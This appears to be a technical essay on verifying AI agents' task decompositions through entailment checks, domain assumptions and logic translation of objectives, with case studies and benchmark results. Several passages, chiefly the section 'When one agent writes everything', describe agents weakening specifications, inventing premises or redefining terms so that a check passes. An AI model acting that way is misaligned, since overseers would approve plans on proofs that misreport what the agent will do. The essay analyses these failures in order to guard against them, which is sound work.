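An entailment check is reliable only if its domain properties are complete and true. If a necessary property is missing, the check rejects a decomposition that would have worked. If the agent fills the gap with a false property, the check approves a decomposition that will fail, because the proof is valid but rests on a false premise.

### Two errors in one migration

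Suppose the shop's owner refuses to freeze writes to the old database. The agent drops subgoal S4 and plans to work at night instead, exporting the records at 2 a.m. (minute 60) and switching the website over at 4 a.m. (minute 180).

If nothing adds records between those times, the plan will work. But unless someone has stated that fact as a domain property, the check rejects the plan, because the solver returns the same counterexample as before, a record created at minute 120, which is now 3 a.m.

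The agent can close the gap with a new domain property:

- D3: ∀r (Old(r, 180) → Old(r, 60)). Nobody adds records to the old database between 2 and 4 a.m.

D3 is the same formula as S4, so the earlier proof still works. But the agent would have made S4 true by blocking writes, whereas it only claims that D3 is true. Suppose a program renews subscriptions at 3 a.m. and adds 600 orders to the old database. D3 is then false, and the new database will lack those 600 orders even though the proof is valid.

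| | Nothing writes at night | A program writes at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Check without D3 | Rejects a good plan | Rejects a bad plan |
| Check with D3 | Approves a good plan | Approves a bad plan |

When the check wrongly rejects a decomposition, it produces a counterexample that someone can investigate, but a wrong approval comes with no such warning. The counterexample also shows what the agent would have to claim to pass, so an agent that keeps revising its premises until the check succeeds may invent that claim.

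KAOS calls statements like D3 domain hypotheses. Van Lamsweerde reserves "domain property" for descriptions that always hold, typically because of a natural law, and uses "domain hypothesis" for less certain ones, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°. Hypotheses deserve more scrutiny, and they tend to change as the world does. *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* explains that they also differ from expectations, because a particular person or device is responsible for meeting an expectation. Nobody is responsible for D3. If the agent replaced it with the expectation "the administrator will pause all night-time programs", it could ask the administrator about it.

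### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people on board died. Requirements engineers use the accident as their standard example of a false domain property, and it still appears in courses such as Atlee, Berry and colleagues' *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (2020).

The example concerns reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft by redirecting the engines' exhaust forwards. It is dangerous in the air, so the software must enable it only on the ground. Easterbrook, who takes the example from Jackson, sets out the argument in four statements:

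- Requirement: reverse thrust is enabled when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and disabled at all other times.
- Specification: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
- First domain property: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- Second domain property: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

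The specification and the two domain properties entail the requirement. But on a wet runway the tyres can aquaplane, or slide on a layer of water, and the wheels may not turn. The second domain property is then false, and software that meets its specification will keep reverse thrust disabled while the aircraft speeds along the runway.

Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from this property, and the official report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) reproduces, gives a more complicated account. On this aircraft, reverse thrust required a load of at least 6,300 kg on the shock absorbers of both main landing gears and did not depend on wheel rotation. The ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift, required either the same load or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The crew could not override these conditions.

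The pilot was flying about 20 knots faster than the recommended landing speed and had banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and the spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only then. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The aircraft could not stop on the wet surface in the remaining 1,275 metres and left the runway at 72 knots. The investigators blamed the crew's decisions and listed the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor.

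The actual design therefore relied on a different link between a sensor and the world, namely that an aircraft is on the runway if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed. This assumption combines two claims. The first is that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the ground. The design relies on this claim to prevent reverse thrust in flight, and the accident gives no reason to doubt it. The second is that an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed, which was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. An engineer who questioned the two claims separately would have had a better chance of noticing that an aircraft could land on one wheel.

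### Why the list is hard to finish

Correcting one false property doesn't guarantee that the others are true. Easterbrook suggests that mice might stow away in the wheel compartments and use the wheels for exercise during the flight, making the wheel sensors send pulses. Since someone can nearly always think of another such case, he advises engineers to assess the risk of each one and decide whether the specification has to handle it. Whether the properties are true and complete is a matter of judgement, unlike the entailment, so two people may disagree about it.

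John McCarthy called the underlying difficulty the qualification problem. A rule like "a person with a rowing boat can cross the river" is false if the oars are missing or the boat leaks, and we can never be sure that a list of such exceptions is complete. Rules about an agent's tools have exceptions too. For example, "running the import command puts the file's records in the new database" is false if the disk is full, the password has expired or another program has locked a table.

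McCarthy responded by letting a program assume that nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. People reason this way all the time, and an agent could hardly act otherwise. Under ordinary entailment, adding a true premise never overturns a conclusion, but with McCarthy's default, learning that the disk is full can overturn the conclusion that the import will work. A successful check therefore rules out only the problems that someone has listed.

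The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns everything that an action leaves unchanged. For 20 actions and 50 facts, a full description could need almost 1,000 statements that a particular action does not affect a particular fact. The KAOS rule that an operation changes only its listed outputs covers only the operations in the model. D3 claims that the old database stays the same for two hours, but a program outside the model changes it. The rule would encourage this error, since none of the agent's own operations writes to the old database during that time.

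### Finding the missing facts

A solver's counterexample is a good place to start looking for missing properties. In the migration, it shows an order that appears at 3 a.m., which raises the question of whether anything adds orders at that time. Someone can answer that, and the agent could check the records from previous nights before claiming that nothing does. But the solver can vary only what the formulas mention, so if they have no term for a blank record, no counterexample will contain one. Counterexamples also don't help to find false properties, because once the premises entail the objective, the solver can't produce a counterexample even if one of them is false.

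Ulfat-Bunyadi and colleagues find hidden assumptions more systematically, by comparing the quantity that matters with the quantity the software can measure and recording an assumption wherever the two differ. For example, a cruise control must determine which lane another car is in, but its radar cannot detect lanes. The software instead estimates the other car's relative position from the radar data, so the designers must record the hypothesis that this position reflects the lane. They apply the same rule to stored data that represents real objects.

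This rule would help with many of the facts an agent relies on. The phone agent that searched a gallery for "flower" relied on the search results in place of the pictures. An agent that reads "12 in stock" on a web page is relying on a database entry in place of boxes on a shelf. The rule shows where an assumption is necessary, but not whether it is true. It also wouldn't reveal D3, which is about other programs, not a measurement.

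Obstacle analysis looks for ways in which a goal could fail. Van Lamsweerde defines an obstacle O to a goal G by three conditions:

- Obstruction: O and the domain properties D together entail that G fails.
- Consistency: D does not rule O out.
- Feasibility: the environment can behave in a way that makes O true.

The engineer can test a doubtful assumption with the same method, by negating it and looking for conditions that would make the negation true. For D3, the obstacle is that a program adds an order at 3 a.m. which is still in the old database at 4 a.m. This meets the obstruction condition because such an order makes D3 false. It is feasible if a program with write permission runs at that time. But it meets the consistency condition only if D3 is removed from the domain properties during the analysis. Otherwise D3 rules out every obstacle to itself, and the engineer will find none.

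Van Lamsweerde illustrates the method with a car that releases its handbrake automatically. The design assumes that the engine speeds up if and only if the driver presses the accelerator. To test this assumption, the engineer looks for cases where the engine might speed up on its own. For example, the air conditioning might start, which is very likely on a hot day, and the car would then release its brake while the driver is waiting. Van Lamsweerde proposes either ignoring a rise in engine speed when the air conditioning is on, or using another signal, such as a button. The first fix needs its own analysis, since a driver who wants to set off with the air conditioning running might find the brake still on.

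Finding an obstacle can lead to a new goal. In van Lamsweerde's train system, a train must stop at a stop signal, but this goal isn't met if the driver doesn't respond. Engineers can therefore add the goal of regularly checking that drivers are responsive. They can also weaken the original goal, assign it to another component or limit the damage if the goal isn't met.

The method's main strength is that it makes people look in places they might otherwise ignore, but it still depends on what they know. Someone has to know that air conditioning affects engine speed before the analysis can use this fact, and domain experts have to judge how likely and how serious each obstacle is. An agent that has never seen the shop's renewal program will not infer from the other domain properties that the program exists.

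### Facts from a language model

A language model trained on text about many databases could suggest that subscription renewals, backups or stock updates might run at night. The solver cannot check whether a suggestion is true or merely plausible, and it uses whatever it receives as a premise.

Accuracy on planning problems doesn't show how reliable such suggestions are. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDDL-Instruct, a 2025 method that trains language models to plan in a formal language, reached up to 94% accuracy on classical planning problems. That figure measures planning, not how often a model would correctly describe an unfamiliar system.

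SAGE, a planner for simulated household robots, provides some evidence about both facts and rules. A language model writes the plan, and a program of about 250 lines checks each action's preconditions, the conditions that must hold for it to succeed. For example, the robot can pick up an object only if it has found the object and its hand is empty. In plans for tasks with two or three goals, about 53% of the steps named an object that was not on the list of visible objects. Some of those objects may have existed out of sight, and the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. Even so, a checker that accepted the models' plans as evidence of what was in the room would often have been wrong.

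People wrote the precondition rules in the main version of SAGE. Bui and colleagues also tested whether a program could find the rules from records of past attempts, each containing the state beforehand, the action and whether it succeeded. The program recovered 14 of the 16 rules in the original simulated homes and 13 of 16 in homes with unfamiliar layouts. In the text game ALFWorld, it scored 0.89 on data it had not used to find the rules. No language model proposed these rules, so the scores do not measure a model's knowledge. They suggest that testing facts against experience can work well in a small world with few kinds of action.

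Mistakes in such rules cause both errors in the migration example. If a rule is too strict, the planner rejects actions that would have succeeded. If it omits a precondition, it falsely implies that the remaining conditions are enough.

Records can also miss domain properties. A program cannot learn that a locked container won't open from records in which no container was ever locked. A shop's records from the past week would show a nightly renewal program but could miss one that runs on the first of the month.

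Having language models propose obstacles would be safer than having them propose domain properties. A false obstacle, such as a backup program that might write to the database, wastes a few minutes of someone's time on checking, whereas a false domain property, such as the claim that nothing writes to the database at night, may lead the agent to lose 600 orders.

### Turning an assumption into a subgoal

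The agent can sometimes make an assumption true instead of trusting it. In the migration, replacing D3 with S4 does this by requiring the agent to block writes and confirm that it has done so. It then doesn't matter whether the renewal program exists, as long as the block applies to it.

If the agent freezes writes by closing the website, it introduces a new domain property, the assumption that every order comes through the website. This is false, because the renewal program will still add its orders. Making the database read-only relies on a much narrower assumption about how the database handles permissions. A good conversion therefore replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to verify.

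The option is also limited by what the agent can control. The agent can't make a runway dry or prevent a supplier from changing a price. Van Lamsweerde notes that if it has to rely on an expectation instead, the expectation may need its own measures, such as written procedures for people to follow. In this case, the option also means two hours without orders, and the owner might reasonably prefer to accept a small risk if the agent can detect a late order in time.

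### Monitoring assumptions

The agent could keep D3 and check whether it stays true. It notes the newest record when it exports the file at 2 a.m. and checks for newer ones just before the switch at 4 a.m. If it finds 600 new orders, it postpones the switch and exports them too. An order might arrive between the last check and the switch, so the owner would still have to allow a freeze of a few seconds.

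A satisfaction argument records which subgoals depend on which assumptions. Van Lamsweerde writes that if an assumption no longer holds, the specifications linked to it must change. The agent can use the same links to find the affected part of its plan. It should then repeat the entailment check, because the remaining subgoals may not be sufficient without the lost assumption.

SAGE shows that checks during a run can be fast. Its program checks an action before the robot carries it out, and checking a whole plan takes about 0.008 milliseconds. In tests with four language models on 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions whose preconditions were not met. For a planner with no other safeguards, it raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by about 11 percentage points. But the checks test whether an action is possible, not whether it serves the goal, and on a separate benchmark of 305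 tasks they did not make the plans any more likely to achieve the right goal.

SAGE also shows how checking a model of the world differs from observing the world. It calculates the current state from the expected effects of the actions completed so far. It can stop a robot from taking a potato out of a fridge that the robot never opened, but it would probably miss that somebody else had closed the fridge after the robot opened it. To monitor D3, an agent has to query the old database again, because calculating what the database should contain would only repeat the assumption.

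Even a direct observation depends on a link between the sensor and the world. The shock absorbers at Warsaw in effect monitored whether the aircraft was on the ground, and for nine seconds they gave a wrong reading. Automatic tests of success can also be unreliable. Bui and colleagues report that one such test scored 8% on reference plans that the simulator had already verified.

A warning must also come while the agent can still act on it. If the agent learns about the renewals before the switch, it can wait, but a warning an hour after it has deleted the old database is useless. Assumptions behind irreversible actions therefore need to be checked immediately before the action. A check is not enough for some assumptions, such as that the new database will keep its records for a year, because nobody can observe in advance that they will hold.

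### Whether exposing an assumption is enough

Defenders of entailment checking can reply that writing down an unproved assumption is still useful, because someone can then inspect it. According to Jackson, many systems that met their specifications failed because of errors in the requirements, including faulty reasoning about the environment. Such reasoning is hard to correct if nobody has written it down. Easterbrook adds that recorded assumptions show where a system is safe to use. Designers may knowingly rely on a property that fails in some places, as long as they keep the system out of those places.

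The entailment check fails if the agent leaves out an assumption that the proof needs, whereas simply asking the agent what it is taking for granted could miss one. Without D3 or something like it, the nightly migration fails the check, however confident the agent is. Many solvers can also report which premises they used, so a reviewer doesn't have to read every fact the agent has collected. The check doesn't catch assumptions hidden in the choice of formulas, such as treating every database entry as a complete order.

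Inspection works only if the reviewer knows the relevant facts. A manager who doesn't know about the renewals might approve "Nobody adds records between 2 and 4 a.m." because it sounds reasonable, but the developer who wrote the renewal program would reject it at once. A reviewer may also be less critical of a statement that comes with a valid proof, although the proof provides no evidence for its premises. If the agent asks people to approve 50 assumptions a day, they will probably stop reading them.

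The wording matters too. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin quotes a passage from the A320's manual that says the ground spoilers extend "at MLG touch down", meaning when the main landing gear touches the runway. The passage does not mention the load on the shock absorbers. At Warsaw, the crew believed that both landing gears had touched down when only the right one had. Ladkin recommends separate names for a condition and for what the system senses, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", to avoid confusing them.

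An agent could apply this advice by stating what it has observed, what it infers and who could confirm it. For the migration, it might write: "I found no orders between 2 and 4 a.m. in the last seven nights. I am assuming there will be none tonight. Can the database administrator confirm that no scheduled program adds any?" The administrator then has a specific question to answer before the export and can see that a week of records is the only evidence for D3.

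## Translating an informal objective into logic

An entailment check tests a plan only against the formula G, which may not match what the person meant. If it doesn't, the plan can pass the check, with every subgoal achieved and every stated fact true, and still produce a result the person did not want.

### One request, three formulas

Suppose a manager tells an agent in October to cut spending on software without disrupting anyone's work. The agent decides that programs nobody has opened lately are safe to cancel, and writes:

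- 30-day formula: Cost₂ < Cost₁ ∧ ∀s (Cancelled(s) → ¬∃p Opened(p, s))

Cost₁ and Cost₂ are the yearly costs before and after the cuts. Opened(p, s) means that person p has opened program s in the last 30 days, and ¬∃p means "there is no person p such that". The formula requires the total cost to fall and the company to cancel only programs that nobody has opened in the last 30 days.

This formula is too weak. The company's accountant uses a tax program only in March. Nobody has opened it since spring, and cancelling it saves money, so a plan to cancel it satisfies the formula. Every premise is true and the proof is valid, but the accountant won't be able to file the company's taxes in March.

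A more cautious agent might write:

- Account formula: Cost₂ < Cost₁ ∧ ∀p ∀s (Has₁(p, s) → Has₂(p, s))

Has₁(p, s) and Has₂(p, s) mean that person p has an account with program s before and after the cuts, respectively. This formula protects the accountant but is too strong. The company pays for two video-calling programs, and twelve employees have accounts with both but use only one. Cancelling the unused one would disrupt nobody, yet the check rejects the plan because twelve people would lose an account.

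A formula can have both faults. The 30-day formula also rules out cancelling the spare video program if one employee opened it by mistake last week.

A third version refers to what people have to do:

- Task formula: Cost₂ < Cost₁ ∧ ∀p ∀t (Needs(p, t) → Can(p, t))

Needs(p, t) means person p has to do task t during the coming year, and Can(p, t) means the remaining programs let p do it. This formula rejects the tax plan and accepts the video plan. But someone has to find out what everyone's tasks are. The formula also leaves open whether a week spent learning a new program counts as disruption, and it accepts a plan that saves only one cent.

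A formula for an objective is more dangerous when it is too weak than when it is too strong, because the agent goes ahead with a bad plan. The reverse is true for a domain property. If the manager mentions that hardly anyone uses an old drawing program and the agent writes that nobody does, the check may approve a plan that removes the program while two people still use it.

### How accurately models translate

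*Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the bottleneck and cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct. That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024), tested models on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain file defines the possible facts and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The models received a domain file and a short text about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms or painting floor tiles, and had to write the problem file.

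Zuo and colleagues compared each answer with a reference. Their program turns both files into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that must hold whenever the goal does, and looks for a one-to-one matching of the objects that makes the graphs identical. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that they had trained on the task. Many of the errors broke conventions, for example by declaring object types that the domain file did not use.

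Newer models have almost solved this benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models up to three attempts at each problem, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a second model call that acted as a critic. They also tested harder problems involving time and numerical quantities. Each table cell gives the result first without and then with a worked example in the prompt.

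| Model | Planetarium: same meaning as reference | Time and numbers: accepted by all checks | Time and numbers: exact match to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 27% / 42% | 50% / 73% | 0% / 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% / 98% | 98% / 97% | 7% / 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 25% / 22% |

The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. An exact match allows different object names but no other differences, and a file with other differences can still be faithful. On Planetarium without a worked example, 77% of Opus 4.7's answers matched exactly, although all had the right meaning. For problems with time and numbers, Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning, so the true rate could be anywhere between the last two columns.

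Even a perfect score on Planetarium would be weak evidence that a model can translate a request like the manager's. Planetarium's texts come from templates that already describe the objects and the goal, and, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, the benchmark assumes a fixed domain description. The model therefore never has to decide whether "disruption" concerns accounts, recent use or tasks.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used less tidy texts. Employees of their company wrote 90 goals, mostly without any experience of PDDL and without seeing the domain files. Half the goals could not be expressed with the available facts and objects, so the right answer was to decline them. Six models from 2025 got 92% to 96% right. Each still wrote a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals, and they did so much more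 often before the prompt listed reasons a goal might be inexpressible. An agent also needs the option to decline, because it cannot build a formula about people's work from a list of subscriptions and prices.

Results for temporal logic vary more. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. On texts whose meaning depends on context, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports 27.8% for its own system and at most 15.4% for general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These general models are older than the GPT-5 models, but the two papers also used different texts and grading, so the difference in their results does not measure how much models have improved.

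One short requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's set defeated the models most of the time. It permits a manual override except during two named conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer was:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here G means "always" and X means "in the next state". The formula requires that if automatic selection is active (a) and neither condition holds (¬e, ¬h), the override is permitted next (p). But when either condition holds, the left side is false, so the formula is true whether or not the override is permitted. The formula therefore omits the prohibition. An agent could make the same mistake with "cancel only programs that nobody needs" by writing "if nobody needs a program, cancel it", which also allows it to cancel needed programs.

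Models also tend to correct what they translate. *FaithformBench* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for turning an invalid statement into a true formula. In one of its examples, which Tolmach and Klaus (2026) repeat in *The proof is in the spec*, the step to be formalized was that if 3^x is 5, then 3^(x+2) is 51. The correct value is 45, nine times 5. A model trained for formalization declared x to be a natural number, which made the premise impossible, since 3^x is never 5 for a natural number. Anything follows from an impossible premise, including the wrong answer. Checking the premises for consistency would expose this particular case. In a study of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that formalizes students' proofs, experts judged the translations of 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones unfaithful, the latter often because the system had repaired a small slip. If a manager's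 request contains a mistake, an agent that quietly repairs it may guess wrong about which part was mistaken.

### Testing a formula for faithfulness

It is easy to test whether a formula is well formed and whether anything can satisfy it, but these tests find few errors of meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the outputs were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true, but about a third as many had the right meaning.

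Another option is to translate the formula back into ordinary language for the user to read. This works well if the translation is literal. "I will cancel only programs that nobody has opened in the last 30 days" might remind the manager of the tax program. But a model that has seen the original request may write "I will keep everything people use", which hides the fault. Translating back can also introduce errors, as it did in four of the 40 unfaithful steps in *LeanSide*. It is safer to use a model that sees only the formula and the definitions of its terms.

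Researchers usually compare a formula with a reference written by an expert. Two temporal formulas are equivalent if exactly the same sequences of states satisfy them, and a program can check this. For specifications of Rust programs, *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether each specification implies the other, which shows whether the generated one may be too weak or too strong. In one example, a function must return a shortest list from a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a function could return [9] and still meet the specification.

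An agent rarely has a reference formula, because if the right formula were available, no translation would be needed. References can also be wrong. Wang, Jiang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found probable defects in 36. If two formulas use different vocabularies, such as accounts in one and tasks in the other, it may also be unclear what equivalence means. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a model as judge for this reason.

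The agent could instead have several models write the formula independently in a shared vocabulary, then use a solver to find an outcome that the formulas classify differently. That outcome would be a good one to ask the user about. Agreement between the formulas would be weaker evidence that they are correct, since models from several companies misread the override requirement in the same way.

Checking a formula against concrete cases does not require a reference formula. The user, or a model, lists statements that should follow from the objective, such as "the accountant can file taxes in March", and the solver checks whether the formula entails them. The 30-day formula fails this test. The list should also include plans the user would welcome, to check whether the formula wrongly rejects them.

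*VerusEval* shows how much such cases can miss. The researchers tested generated specifications on sample inputs and outputs. These tests rejected 23.6% of the specifications that had already passed verification. Of those that passed every test, the verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference, although a failed proof does not always mean a real difference. The researchers then deliberately altered 943 specifications. The tests caught 82% of the changes, but none of the 72 that made the requirements on the output too strict. All the correct outputs in the tests came from the reference program, and the stricter specifications still accepted them. An agent that tries its formula only on its own plan can miss the same kind of error, because it never checks whether the formula rules out other good plans.

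Mutation testing checks a specification against altered versions of a finished solution. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates variants of a program that behave differently from the original and counts how many the specification rejects. If too many pass, a model has to strengthen the specification. For the manager's request, the agent could add "cancel the payroll program" or "cancel the tax program" to its plan and check whether the formula rejects the result. This finds formulas that are too weak, but it assumes the original solution is correct, so it won't reveal a mistake already in the agent's plan, such as cancelling the tax program. Some variants are also good plans, and strengthening the formula until it rejects them would make it too strong.

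The manager has to confirm the formula, since only the manager knows what they want. A manager who can't read logic will need help. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest pairing each formula with an explanation and a timeline that shows when each condition must hold, and they advise particular care with "if … then". A solver can also produce example cases for the manager to judge. "Under this rule I could cancel the tax program. Is that all right?" is much easier to answer than whether the 30-day formula is correct.

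A language model cannot yet reliably replace this review. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic, so a current model might do better.

### When one agent writes everything

The risk grows when one agent writes the objective's formula, the assumptions and the plan. Suppose it starts with the task formula and plans to cancel the tax program, and the check fails. The agent can change the plan, or it can redefine "needs" as "has used in the last 30 days", which makes the check succeed. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement.

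A model can write an unfaithful specification without deliberately cheating. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models programming problems in ordinary language, each with an incorrect program, and asked for a formal specification of what the problem required. They did not mention that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification would expose the fault, but the models wrote one for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs.

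Most of the other specifications were malformed, failed verification for the wrong reasons or were too complicated to classify. In 185 cases, the wrong program passed, 74 times because the specification was too weak to reveal the fault and 111 times because it described what the faulty program did instead of what the problem required. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, only 33 wrong programs passed, 27 of them because the specification described the faulty program's behavior.

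The researchers also had the models work out the requirements from the text alone before seeing the program. This raised the total successes across the three models only from 676 to 680. Allowing up to three rounds of repair raised the total to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with repair. Its specifications were most often correct after one round, and further changes may have moved them towards the faulty code. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered all these figures.

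Working out the objective first is not enough if the agent can revise it after seeing the plan. A system can lock the formula before planning begins, as Turing Agent does with its main theorem, and have an agent that never sees the plan write it. The system can also log every later change. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) compares the conditions a model received with those it returned, and labels each as equivalent, strengthened or weakened. For an agent's objective, a solver can also find an outcome that the new formula allows and the old one did not. The user would then see that redefining "needs" lets the agent cancel the tax program.

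The assumptions need the same protection, because an agent can also assume what it was supposed to show, as in the trivial decompositions of the database migration. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a model doing this in a proof about a program. The researchers catch it by comparing the assumptions before and after the model's work. An agent planning a real task has to add some assumptions, so an automated check can't reject every new one, but it can list them for a person to inspect.

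### Objectives without a clear condition of success

Some objectives have no faithful formula because there is no definite point at which they are achieved. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2004) separates functional goals, which engineers can establish "in a clear-cut sense", from quality goals, also called softgoals, which in general they can't. A website can be easier or harder to use, but there is no definite point at which it becomes easy to use. Engineers therefore use softgoals to compare alternatives and choose between them, instead of proving that a design satisfies them.

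The manager's request mixes the two. That everyone can still do their tasks is a condition a plan either meets or fails. That the changes should bother people as little as possible is a softgoal. Suppose three plans pass the check for the task formula:

| Plan | Yearly saving | People who must learn a new program |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 4 |
| B | $42,000 | 60 |
| C | $25,000 | 9 |

Plan C is worse than plan A on both counts, so the agent can drop it. The choice between A and B depends on how much inconvenience $12,000 is worth, which is for the manager to decide. The agent could turn the softgoal into a formula by allowing at most ten people to switch programs. That arbitrary limit would rule out B but accept both A and C, because entailment only checks whether a plan meets the condition.

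Partial satisfaction causes a different problem. An objective such as "at least 95% of staff can carry on as before" has a clear condition, but the shortfalls of its subgoals add up, as failure probabilities do. If one subgoal is that at least 95% of staff keep the design tools they need, and another is the same for the office tools, together they guarantee only that 90% of staff keep both. The percentage also doesn't show who is affected. In a company of 200, disrupting the work of ten people in different departments may be a nuisance, but if those ten are the whole payroll department, the company can't pay its staff.

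Van Lamsweerde reported that several industrial projects had goals that a system could satisfy only in some percentage of cases, and that engineers lacked a simple yet precise way to reason about them. An agent can avoid some of the difficulty by asking which failures are unacceptable and writing strict conditions that rule them out, such as that payroll must always keep its tools. It can then measure and compare the remaining percentage.

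### Objectives that become clear during the work

People often find out what they want only when they see the options. The manager may not think of the designers' software until it appears on a list of possible cuts, and then insist on keeping it. According to van Lamsweerde, interviews and the study of transcripts and other sources took 43% of the effort in typical KAOS projects, compared with 33% for building the models. Most translation benchmarks leave out this stage of gathering information. Rosa and colleagues note that their tests assume the user describes the whole problem at once.

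The agent can start collecting the contracts, prices and usage records under a provisional objective, because none of that work cancels anything. It has to settle the final formula before it takes a step it can't reverse, and a natural time to ask the manager about it is when the list of possible cuts is ready.

When the objective changes, the agent may not have to repeat the whole check. If the old formula entails the new one, the premises that entailed the old formula also entail the new one, so the earlier approval still holds. This happens if the manager relaxes a condition, for instance by deciding that the company no longer needs the drawing program. If the manager adds a condition, the old formula usually doesn't entail the new one, so the agent has to check the remaining plan again and check the new condition against what it has already done. For example, if it has cancelled the designers'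 software, restoring the subscription may cost more than it did before.

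## Checks that stop short of proof

An agent that cannot state its objective as a formula can still check its decomposition in weaker ways. The table lists four, starting with the one that relies most on a program rather than a model's judgment.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal interfaces | A formal plan, and a model's output in a fixed format | Accepted or rejected output, and runs that break a stated rule | A misreading in the correct format |
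| Test for each subtask | The subtask's result and the planner's conditions for it | Pass or fail | Missing subgoals, and results that meet a loose condition |
| Written argument with evidence | A requirement, a rationale and the inputs it relies on | A file whose inputs a program has confirmed | Faulty reasoning, and inputs nobody listed |
| Model's judgment | The objective and the steps in ordinary language | A verdict, usually with reasons | Whatever the model overlooks |

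Most systems that use such checks test whether each subtask's result is right, but few test whether the results together would achieve the objective. The shop's original migration would pass the subtask tests even though it lost the late orders.

### Formal interfaces around informal subtasks

Some steps need a language model even when a conventional program can manage the rest. *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, 2026) describes such a design for scheduling meetings. A person first draws a goal model, a diagram that splits goals into subgoals and tasks. Fixed rules then translate the diagram into IndiGolog, an agent programming language based on a logic of actions.

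The IndiGolog program controls what happens and in what order. It collects the participants' constraints, by email or through an online poll, and then uses a constraint solver to find a time. The language model only reads the emails. For each email, it must return three lists: times when the participant is available, times they would prefer, and times they could meet if necessary. The program can check these lists against the goal specifications and the domain properties.

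Because the plan is formal, the IndiGolog interpreter can search for runs that break a rule, such as choosing a time before every important participant has replied. This resembles a solver's search for counterexamples, but it covers only rules that someone has written down. The interpreter can also look for a run that achieves the goal. Finding one shows that the plan can work, but entailment would require that it always does.

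Suppose a participant writes that Tuesday is possible only before noon, and the model lists the whole day as available. The list has the correct format, so the program may schedule the meeting for Tuesday afternoon. Banihashemi and colleagues do not establish how accurately language models interpret such input, and they report no measurements of their design.

*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) checks the whole plan. Its verifier approves a plan only if every action's preconditions are established facts or follow from them, and applying the actions' effects in order produces a state that meets the goal. The verifier's inference rules are sound but incomplete, so it may reject a good plan or request more information, but it approves a bad one only if its facts or action descriptions are wrong.

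### A test for each subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, whose planner writes tests along with the subtasks. Some tests are short Python programs that check a result's format or value. Others are instructions in ordinary language that a second model uses to check results such as summaries. A smaller model carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task, and its result must pass every test. After three failed attempts at a subtask, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan.

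The table shows results on school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult programming (BigCodeBench-Hard) and competition mathematics (Olympiads). GPT-4.1 was the planner and GPT-4o mini did the subtasks, and both models are now old.

| | GSM8K | BigCodeBench-Hard | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: GPT-4.1 alone | 91.8% | 36.5% | 40.8% |
| Correct: subtasks without tests | 57.2% | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| Correct: subtasks with a general reviewer | 87.0% | 28.4% | 29.0% |
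| Correct: VeriMAP | 93.6% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| False approvals by VeriMAP | 6.4% | 23.0% | 55.4% |

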